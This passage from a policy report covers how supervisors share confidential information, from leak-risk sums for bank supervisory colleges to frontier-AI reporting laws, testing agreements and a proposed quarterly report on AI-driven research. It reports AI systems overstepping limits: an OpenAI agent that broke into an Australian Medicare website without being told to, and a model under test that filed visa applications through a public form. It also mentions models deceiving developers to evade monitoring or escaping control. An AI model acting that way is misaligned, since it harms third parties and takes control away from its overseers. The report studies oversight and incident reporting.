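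Suppose that each authority with a copy of Tarn's file has a 2% chance of leaking it in any given year. This figure is an assumption, not an estimate. Suppose also that the risks are independent, so a leak at one authority doesn't change the chance of a leak at another. Each authority then has a 98% chance of keeping the file secret for a year. The chance that all *n* of them do so is 0.98ⁿ, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

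| Authorities that receive the file | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the home supervisor | 2% | 9.6% |
| 3, the core college | 5.9% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 39.7% |
| 12, the universal college | 21.5% | 70.2% |

One authority that keeps the file for five years creates the same risk of a leak as five authorities that each keep it for one year. A rule that recipients must destroy old copies can therefore reduce the risk as much as a smaller college would, without excluding any authority.

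The risks are unlikely to be equal in practice. If one of the twelve authorities has a 10% chance of leaking within a year and the others 2% each, the chance of a leak in that year rises to 27.9%. Excluding that authority would lower the chance by eight percentage points, to 19.9%, while excluding any of the others would lower it by only about 1.5 points. A home supervisor that wants to protect a file should therefore look for the recipient most likely to leak before removing small hosts.

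In 2026 two American bank regulators, the FDIC and the OCC, proposed letting banks share confidential supervisory information with more recipients and in more situations without asking permission first. The OCC's proposal would also remove references to possible criminal referral for unauthorised disclosure, according to Morrison Foerster.

#### Why a common platform changes the sum

The twelve supervisors could instead read the file on one secure website. This can make leaks rarer but much larger, because there is only one system to break into, but a single break-in could expose everything the twelve had posted there. If the website had a 2% yearly chance of a break-in and nothing else could go wrong, the yearly chance of a leak would be 2% instead of 21.5%. But the chance of all twelve authorities losing their papers in the same year would also be 2%, whereas with separate, independent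 systems it would be practically zero (0.02¹²).

Employees could still leak what they read on the website. Suppose each authority's 2% risk consists of about 1% from its computers and 1% from its staff. Replacing the twelve computer systems with one equally secure website would cut the yearly chance of a leak from about 21% to about 12%. However, the website would attract more capable hackers because it would hold more information. It would no longer reduce the chance of a leak if its own yearly risk exceeded 11.4%, the combined risk of the twelve systems it replaced. It could be the worse choice even well below that level, because this calculation counts the loss of one authority's copy and the loss of the whole archive as one leak each.

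The same concern applies within a single agency. SIFMA calls federal agencies' systems "concentrated repositories" of information about many firms. After the email breach, the OCC ordered outside reviews of BankNet and Large File Transfer, which many banks use to send it documents, even though investigators had found no sign that the hackers had got beyond the email system.

Authorities with separate systems can share a weakness if they depend on the same supplier. In December 2024 the US Treasury revealed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had entered its network through an outside provider. Stolen email also makes the next break-in easier, because a hacker who has read an official's correspondence can write a convincing message to the official's foreign contacts.

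### Safeguards and what they cost

In a reading room, visitors can read a document but not take it away, so they have no copy to leak. In July 2026 American bank supervisors announced a version of this for the most sensitive papers, such as network diagrams, detailed results of security tests and succession plans. Under the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), examiners will consider reading such papers at the bank or on its systems, or accepting redacted or summarised versions. They may still take a copy if they need one for the record.

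The statement could affect foreign supervisors, although it does not mention them. If the Federal Reserve has only read a document at Tarn's New York branch, it has no copy to send to the home supervisor in A. A's examiners would have to make do with the Federal Reserve's notes or visit the branch themselves.

Banks would like to go further. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) recommends that firms keep control of most sensitive material, including board papers and internal audit results, and let regulators view it on the firms' systems. It also recommends that they withhold succession plans and the most sensitive security test results altogether. SIFMA represents the firms under examination. Under its proposal, the software would record what examiners viewed, so a dishonest manager could see which loans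 they suspected. The firm could also move the evidence out of reach, as happened when BCCI's records went to Abu Dhabi.

An authority could avoid these problems by running its own reading room, but this would mainly burden distant hosts. An examiner from D would have to travel to A to read a report and could not easily compare it with D's own files.

#### Summaries

A summary can go to more people because it gives away less if it leaks. SIFMA acknowledges that preparing one takes extra work. A bigger drawback is that readers cannot check the author's judgement or notice something the author missed. During the valsartan contamination, regulators needed details of the manufacturing process to work out which other drugs to test. Summaries are therefore better suited to authorities that only need to know whether there is a problem than to those that must act on it.

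Spoken briefings leave out the document altogether, but people take notes. As SIFMA points out, the notes then need the same protection.

#### Named readers and marked copies

An authority can limit a report to a list of named readers, so that fewer people could leak it and investigators know whom to check first if it leaks. SIFMA's 2025 letter describes an inspector general's report which found that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not do enough to restrict access to confidential supervisory information. If the list is short, though, the right person may be unavailable when a bank starts to fail.

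A list of named readers does not stop a trusted reader from leaking, and it would not have stopped the OCC's hackers, who used a stolen account that could open other people's mailboxes. Encryption can help if only the named readers, and not administrators, hold the keys. But the authority may then lose the document if a reader loses a key, and it will find its own records harder to search. Software that blocked confidential attachments to private addresses would be simpler and might have stopped an employee like Gross, since there would have been around 20 chances to catch him.

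Marked copies help trace a leak. Each recipient gets a version with a small difference, such as a hidden number or a slightly changed phrase, and the owner records who received which. If one recipient's version appears in a newspaper, the owner can start by investigating that recipient. But the mark identifies only the copy, which a hacker may have stolen from the recipient. A reporter who paraphrases the document leaves the mark out, and someone with two copies can compare them and remove the differences. Preparing and recording the versions also takes time, and partners may see the marks as a sign of distrust.

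Writing "confidential" on a document does much less. Bansal told colleagues that the papers were highly confidential as he forwarded them.

To help detect altered documents, an authority can compute a report's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and give it to its partners before sending the report. If a suspicious version later appears, the partners can check whether it matches the code without publishing the original. This takes little effort, but a mismatch does not prove forgery, because a genuine text that someone has retyped will not match either.

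#### Breach notice

An authority that learns quickly of a breach elsewhere can warn the bank, change passwords or prepare for the information to become public. The three American agencies promised in their July 2026 statement to notify affected banks within 72 hours. Nobody can enforce that promise, whereas a binding rule requires banks to report their own serious incidents to the agencies within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*).

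The promise is also weaker than it appears. The Federal Reserve's press release, *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), describes a limit of 72 hours "after discovery", but in the statement itself the period begins only when the agency has good reason to believe there was a breach and has determined which banks it affected. The OCC confirmed its breach on 12 February 2025 and was still reading the stolen emails in mid-April to find out whose information they contained, so it could have waited all that time without breaking such a promise.

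The OCC's letter to chief executives suggests a quicker method. The agency offered banks a list of the email domains that appeared in the stolen messages, so that they could check their records of what they had sent. An authority could similarly warn foreign partners within days by naming the affected mailboxes before it had read their contents. Some warnings would be false alarms, and news of a breach could leak and worry depositors. Partners that wanted this protection would have to write it into their memoranda, since the agencies made their promise only to banks.

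Notice of an intrusion also depends on someone detecting it. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve's inspector general reported weaknesses in how security incidents are identified and resolved (Volkova, 2026, *Fed watchdog flags gaps in security incident oversight*).

#### Suspending a partner

An authority can stop sending information to a partner that has leaked or suffered a breach. That limits further losses but doesn't protect the files the partner already holds. If A's supervisor stopped sharing with C after a hack and C responded by doing the same, A would know less about Tarn's second-largest foreign office just when the hackers might be using the stolen information to attack it.

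The banks responded to the OCC breach in a more limited way, stopping electronic transfers but leaving on-site examination in place. Supervisors could likewise suspend electronic transfers and share information by telephone, visits or paper for a time, though these methods are slower.

The two sides may then disagree about when it is safe to resume sharing. The OCC gave banks independent assurances about some of its systems, but SIFMA argued that firms should not have to reconnect fully until the systems met the firms' own standards. Supervisors could agree in advance on what kind of breach justifies a pause, which channels stay open, and which outside test the partner must pass before normal sharing resumes. Without such terms, the authority whose information leaked has to choose between ending the exchange and carrying on as before.

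## What governments now tell each other about frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, now give governments confidential reports about their work. Several authorities hold these reports, under laws that differ on whether anyone abroad may see them. Governments have also agreed to cooperate on testing models. But in September 2026 the White House asked two American companies to keep new models from British testers. That same month, Australia learned that an American company's AI had broken into a government website almost three months earlier.

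### Who holds the reports, and who may send them abroad

#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using a model inside the company. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

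A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon.

Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Companies submit both kinds of report through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

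The Office or the state's attorney general may pass incident reports and reports from employees who raise concerns to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The list of recipients includes no foreign government. The law doesn't expressly forbid sending a report abroad, but a cautious official would probably treat the list as complete.

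The summaries of internal use are harder to share, because this provision does not cover them. The Office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. Foreign officials can't obtain them as members of the public either, because California's public records law exempts the reports.

An incident report could still reach another country through the federal government. California sets no conditions on what federal officials do with a report, so they would not need the state's consent to pass it on. A developer might also have to tell a foreign authority directly. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and the law does not require that authority to be American.

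From January 2027 the Office must also produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. These reports could show other governments which problems are becoming more common, but the information will be anonymous, aggregated and too old to serve as a warning.

#### The European Union

Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU where necessary. The two sides must first have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality".

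The Commission has information worth sharing with other governments. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of each of their most advanced models, and to report serious incidents.

The Act requires adequate secrecy, while the EU's banking directive requires secrecy at least equivalent to its own. The Act's looser standard may make an agreement easier to reach, but it also leaves more room to argue about whether a particular country qualifies. The gateway also allows sharing only with regulatory authorities. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, has no regulatory powers, so the Commission might have to send a report to another British body.

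#### Washington

The US federal government gets much of its information about frontier AI through voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had made testing agreements with the government, as Anthropic and OpenAI had in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI had also signed updated memoranda.

On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force declared that companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models, and described reporting as a national security obligation. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays the story, which Axios broke. The day before the declaration, Anthropic had told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May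 and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them.

The statement included no penalties or means of enforcement, so its effect depends on how much companies want to stay on good terms with the White House, which is probably quite a lot. The published accounts do not mention sharing the reports with allies. Because the administration treats reporting as a national security matter, it may find it easier to share them with intelligence partners than with foreign regulators.

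Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in October that companies should have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that this would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in that work. California's summaries need only cover catastrophic risks from internal use, so a company could comply with the state's law without explaining how much of its research AI now does.

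#### A weaker American testing centre

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the natural American partner for foreign AI institutes. It recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute was filling in.

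CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Two former officials say the administration recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

Both could be true, but the change makes things harder for foreign institutes, because their technical counterparts at CAISI may be willing to share a finding but not have the authority to. Allies also depend more on private exchanges now that the centre no longer publishes new evaluations.

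#### Britain

The government set up AISI in 2023, and soon afterwards the institute began testing models from leading companies before their release. The companies take part voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot compel them to share a model without new legislation.

AISI therefore holds its own test results as well as what companies choose to tell it. Its results are more useful to other governments than a company's own account because they are independent. But a company that volunteers access can ask AISI to limit what it passes on, and can refuse access next time if it dislikes the result.

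The secrecy law for British financial regulators does not cover AISI's work on AI. The institute may therefore be freer to share information, but companies and foreign partners cannot look in the Treasury's regulations to see who may receive it.

### What the institutes have agreed to share

Britain and the United States signed the first prominent agreement between AI institutes in 2024. According to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, the two institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and let experts move between them. Joint testing is the most ambitious of these promises because both governments can observe a model's behaviour directly instead of relying on a summary.

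The two countries also helped found an international network of AI institutes that year. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reflecting its emphasis on how to test models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count institutes like AISI in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Britain helped set up several of these institutes.

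Britain has a separate agreement with Australia's institute. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute* describes cooperating on good testing practice and sharing research findings. A typical finding might be that a popular test underestimates how well models can hack. Governments can exchange this without naming a company or revealing a secret, but Australia would not learn from it that a particular company's model had just attacked an Australian website.

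#### Britain and Canada

The agreement between Britain and Canada goes further on sensitive information. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced on 13 October, builds on a May 2024 partnership between the two countries' institutes. The governments plan to exchange information regularly on what frontier models can do and the risks they pose. They will also work on common security standards and explore exchanging staff and coordinating their tests.

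They also promise better arrangements for sharing information, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which have shared intelligence for decades. Their officials already have secure networks, security clearances and rules for handling each other's secrets, so Britain and Canada would not have to build these from scratch for AI.

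However, these channels were built for intelligence. A model tester at Canada's institute might lack the clearance to read a report sent this way, and an official with clearance might not understand its technical details. France, Japan and the EU are outside the group. The announcement also leaves unclear whether "sensitive reporting" includes a company's confidential account of its own model or only intelligence about how hostile states use AI.

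Bank supervisors would find the published terms of the British and Canadian announcement short on detail. Unlike the ECB's memorandum with New York's supervisor, they include no rules on requests or originator consent, although the governments may have agreed some privately. They also don't specify whether Britain needs a company's permission before giving Canada information that the company volunteered to AISI.

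### The White House and Britain's access to new models

By the summer of 2026 the US government had begun to control who could use the most capable American models. In June it imposed temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and cut off foreign users. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had imposed the restrictions through a rare directive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that limited releases were not the company's "preferred long term model". According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

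Anthropic launched its next restricted model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In April AISI had tested an earlier version, Mythos Preview, and found it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network.

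Anthropic did not explain its decision. The Cabinet Office, quoted in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, avoided criticising the company and pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier. At that stage, one withheld model could have been an exception.

#### The request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and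 GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier. Either American officials had already finished reviewing that model, or they had applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested.

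The security argument has some force, because a model that is good at hacking can find weaknesses in a country's software, and the government that gets it first can start repairing them first. But a test in London doesn't make American systems less secure unless someone leaks the model or misuses what the testers learn. The argument is therefore a clearer reason for strict security at AISI than for making AISI wait. If AISI had to wait, Britain, which uses much of the same software, would learn later what the model could do to its systems. Washington would keep the advantage of early repairs for itself, much as a home supervisor may gain by delaying bad news about a bank.

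The delay could also be long if CAISI had to do the review on its small budget. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had already called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. So the American policy could leave AISI waiting while the weaker centre tests first.

#### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed the Telegraph's claim that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately. The restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

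Butcher also writes that the White House's order had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. This is possible, but the company had already withheld the model more than three weeks before Politico's report. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said only that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. It isn't clear from the public evidence whether officials had asked for the restriction by then or the company expected them to object.

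Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, counting from Politico's report. Britain regained access through an informal decision in Washington, so it has little protection against losing access again. The 2024 partnership included a promise to share access to models, but it did not prevent the White House from making the request.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, drew a broader conclusion from the Mythos 5.1 case. He thought that Washington increasingly treated its lead in AI as a security asset, and so might see a British-led network that depended on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

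Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. A British law could stop a company from selling an untested model in Britain. But if the US government still told the company not to provide the model, the company would have to give up the British market or defy its own government. The threat of losing British customers would have little effect for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had limited to selected American organisations.

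The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had to wait. It began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and by then Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1. A government that receives an older model can still learn about its weaknesses, but it may underestimate what hackers could do with the newest one.

### OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website

The dispute over AISI was about access to models before release, while Australia's problem was that nobody told its government about something a model had already done.

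Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending. It was an internal version without the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

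| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare website | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website has a security flaw | 88 |
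| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have learned of the incident | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". That volume helps explain why OpenAI didn't record the incident until August, though a company that gives an agent access to the internet could be expected to notice a break-in sooner. OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Australia.

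OpenAI emailed the news to an address where the public reports security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability" and said that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records and offered to brief the agency's security staff. Someone reading the inbox might not have realised at once that a leading AI company was reporting an attack by its own system.

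Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the message. Its security staff then spent several days checking the flaw before the news reached the top of government. Australian officials were responsible for nine of the 92 days between the breach and 19 September, and OpenAI for the other 83, so noticing the message sooner would have shortened the delay only slightly.

The direct damage was small. Fortune's *Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says OpenAI took too long* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as calling the information "not particularly sensitive", and the government had since published it. Marles was worried that the agent had broken in without anyone telling it to. Officials were also not confident that they knew what it had done until the briefing on 22 September, so another government would have learned little from a copy of the original email.

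#### Why no existing arrangement covered it

California's law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the breach. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Even if OpenAI had filed a report, the Australian government was not on California's list of recipients.

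The White House's reporting rule came three weeks after Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach. The rule might cover a similar incident now, but the published accounts do not explain whether the US government would then warn the country whose website a model had attacked. It is also unclear whether any American agency knew about the breach before Australia did.

The agreements between institutes would not have helped much either. The Australian AI Safety Institute's agreement with its British partner, AISI, covered sharing research findings, and nothing suggests that AISI knew about the breach. The Australian institute learned of it from within its own government, nine days after OpenAI's email. Bank supervisors avoid part of this problem by naming contacts in their memoranda, so that an urgent letter doesn't wait in a public inbox.

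Australia has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and its government plans AI safety legislation in 2027. An inquiry will consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime. The possibility of prosecution gives companies a reason to report more carefully, but it may also make them consult their lawyers before telling a foreign government anything. OpenAI announced its own framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such incidents.

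### Weaknesses in cryptography

Governments may soon have to decide how to share a more dangerous kind of finding. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the US government about weaknesses they found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings. They do not think the weaknesses pose an immediate threat to the public.

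It is unclear whether the companies or the US government have told allied governments about the findings. Allies often rely on the same cryptographic methods, so they would need time to replace any that were no longer safe. But each new recipient would add to the risk of a leak, which could show attackers where to look before the repairs were finished. The Five Eyes' intelligence agencies could share such findings secretly and would have no reason to announce it, so the lack of a public announcement is weak evidence that the allies know nothing.

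## Applying the banking and drug models to AI developers' reports

Researchers have begun to propose rules for what governments should tell each other about frontier AI, and some use bank supervision as a model. Most of their proposals cover only one part of the problem, such as which information to share or which governments to trust with it.

### What researchers have proposed

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts the information that the British and American AI institutes hold into three tiers. The tier depends on whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security, and on whether the information includes a company's trade secrets.

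| Tier | Examples | Whom to share it with |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Testing standards, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute | The whole international network, by default |
| "Gray area" | Test results after a model's release, forecasts, detailed testing methods | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, trade secrets | Perhaps particular allies, but not the network |

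Much of a developer report would fall into the top tier. Thurnherr suggests that pairs of allies might share such material but does not explain how.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, starts from a promise sixteen companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to give trusted actors, such as their home governments, safety information too sensitive to publish. Belfield lists what a company could disclose before it trains a new model, including the dates, the computing power, the data, the capabilities it expects and the people who will test the result. Governments could check these items against each other. For example, if a company planned to use ten times as much computing power but predicted no new capabilities, they could ask it to explain why. Belfield suggests that the company tell the public only that its security is adequate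 and give its home government the details, but does not discuss when that government should share them with another.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) makes the fullest use of the banking model, applying it to AI models that companies use internally. Under its proposal, a coordinator in each jurisdiction would collect reports on a standard form and send them to specialists who could act on them. The American, British and EU coordinators would use the same form and recognise each other's work. Mehta compares this to the way national supervisors apply the Basel Committee's standards.

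In *From principles to practice*, Borgogno and Perrazzelli (2025) of Italy's central bank also want authorities to coordinate directly. They think a comprehensive treaty on AI is unlikely soon.

Thurnherr, Belfield and Mehta do not propose a supervisory college for each developer or FDA-style certification of recipients. Both ideas, and most of the details of how they might work for AI, are extrapolations from banking and drug regulation.

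### Adapting each part

#### The gateway

A gateway is of little use until an authority has reports to share through it. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* describes supervision as combining strong powers to gather information with discretion to act on it. No American agency has both for frontier AI.

CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a White House review of a plan based on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Google has proposed that companies submit models for testing up to thirty days before release. A body modeled on FINRA could become the home supervisor, but it would also need reports on models that companies never release.

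Congress could then copy section 3109, the American gateway for bank supervisors. It would have to add government testing institutes to the permitted recipients, because Britain's AISI is not a regulator. The new gateway should also cover information that companies volunteer, and protect reports from abroad against freedom-of-information requests. Bank law leaves it unclear whether a company keeps legal privilege over its lawyers' advice when one government sends that advice to another, so the new law should settle that.

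Company consent is a quicker route. An AI developer could now sign letters, like those drug companies sign for Project Orbis, allowing its home government to share its reports with named foreign authorities. But consent might not be enough if the White House objected, as it did to early British testing.

#### Screening recipients

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four qualities to look for in a government body that receives developers' information: secure systems, technical competence, the power and resources to respond, and independence. The EBA's comparison of secrecy laws would cover only a small part of this list. The FDA's requirement of "demonstrated ability" comes closer, but it would also need to include computer security.

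An AI home supervisor could hire outside experts to try to break into a recipient's network before sending it anything. It could also certify recipients separately for each type of information, so that an institute cleared to read trend figures would not automatically see security weaknesses. A trial period could use harmless material from Thurnherr's lowest tier. The FDA and the EU spent more than a decade on this stage, but governments overseeing AI would have to complete it in months. The home supervisor should pass the same tests, since its files would be the most attractive target.

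#### The memorandum

The ECB's memorandum with New York's bank supervisor already contains most of the terms that AI authorities would need, including named contacts, originator consent and notice of demands from courts. It lacks a rule against using the information to build AI or plan intelligence operations, because bank supervisors do not need one.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. Under it, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum reports concrete improvements at member firms in the first year but gives no examples. Governments could adopt a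 similar list of permitted purposes.

The Forum also warns that companies will disclose less if joining a voluntary exchange exposes them to reporting duties. A possible compromise comes from American drug law, which lets foreign governments use trade secrets from factory inspections only for civil regulation. An AI memorandum could likewise bar prosecutors from using a shared report about a near miss while letting them collect their own evidence. The drawback is that a government might know about a crime and be unable to use the best proof of it.

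#### One college for each developer

Suppose an American company called Marram develops frontier models. Its home supervisor could run a core college with AISI and the EU's AI Office, and a wider college that also included Canada, Japan, Australia and other allies.

Bank supervisors choose a college's members largely by the size of a bank's local offices. This would not work for Marram, which might have no office in a country where millions of people and several hospitals use its models. The home supervisor would have to consider how much each country depends on Marram, where Marram's data centres are, and which authorities can test a model or respond to a warning. It should publish these criteria, since host supervisors of banks have often struggled to find out why a college excluded them. The AI Office would need permission before passing a document to any of the EU's 27 member states.

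Separate colleges could miss problems that several developers share. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no reporting duty that required anyone to combine reports from different companies. But Mehta points out that a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also work against another's. AI authorities could set up clusters like the drug regulators', with one each for hacking, biological weapons and models that escape control. Mehta proposes similar working groups.

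#### Leaks

After the OCC breach, banks stopped electronic transfers but kept talking to their examiners. AI authorities could agree in advance on a similar partial pause. They would also have to tell the developer about a suspected breach on the day they discovered it, without waiting to learn what the intruder had taken, because the developer may be able to fix a weakness before anyone exploits it. Marram could file a short plan for what it would do if the most sensitive parts of each report leaked.

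#### A duty to warn

Bank supervisors promise to warn each other, but in language that leaves room for delay. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, offer firmer triggers. They designed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tested them on ten cases. Three events would require immediate escalation even without confirmed harm: a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer's loss of control. The precedent is the international health rule that a country must report any case of smallpox. California's law, by contrast, requires companies to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death, injury or property damage.

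These triggers may not have covered the OpenAI agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare website. A memorandum could remove the doubt by adding a trigger for any case in which a model enters a computer system in another country without permission. The home supervisor would then have 24 hours from the first credible evidence to call a contact in the affected country who is always on duty. The developer should call the affected country too, so that the warning does not depend on the home supervisor's goodwill.

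The Frontier Model Forum cautions that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the cause. The first message should therefore state only what happened, where, and how to stop it.

### A quarterly report on AI doing AI research

A company's use of AI to develop better AI is a good test of these arrangements because outsiders can see little of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing, and urges governments to consider requiring standard reports.

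In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures and rate how sensitive each would be. They recommend that companies report confidentially to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. The measures they consider best suited to this are AI's role in major decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how a company divides its computing power, and computing's share of research spending.

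Suppose Marram's report for January to March reaches its home supervisor on 30 April. It has five parts, and the home supervisor could distribute them like this:

| Part of the report | Who receives it | In what form | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend figures | The core college; the wider college | Exact figures for the core, ranges for the others | By mid-May |
| Incidents | The core college and any affected country; the wider college | Full accounts for the first group, short descriptions for the others | Serious incidents within 24 hours, the rest by mid-May |
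| Capability results | The core college; the wider college | Scores and test conditions, without instructions for producing dangerous behaviour | Core before release, wider college on release |
| Unrepaired security weaknesses | Authorities that can repair or defend the affected systems | Encrypted, for named readers | At once; the rest of the college after repair |
| Training methods | The home supervisor | Read at Marram's offices, with no copy taken | The college learns the effect by mid-May, and the method only if safety requires it |

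#### Trend figures

Marram spent $5 billion on research during the quarter, of which $3.9 billion (78%) went to computing, up from 72% a year earlier. This increase may mean that AI is replacing researchers, but higher chip prices could also cause it. The core college can check how much computing power Marram's own research agents used. Chan and colleagues rate that figure as highly sensitive because competitors can learn from it what a company can afford and how productive its research is. The wider college mainly needs to know that automation is increasing, so a range is enough.

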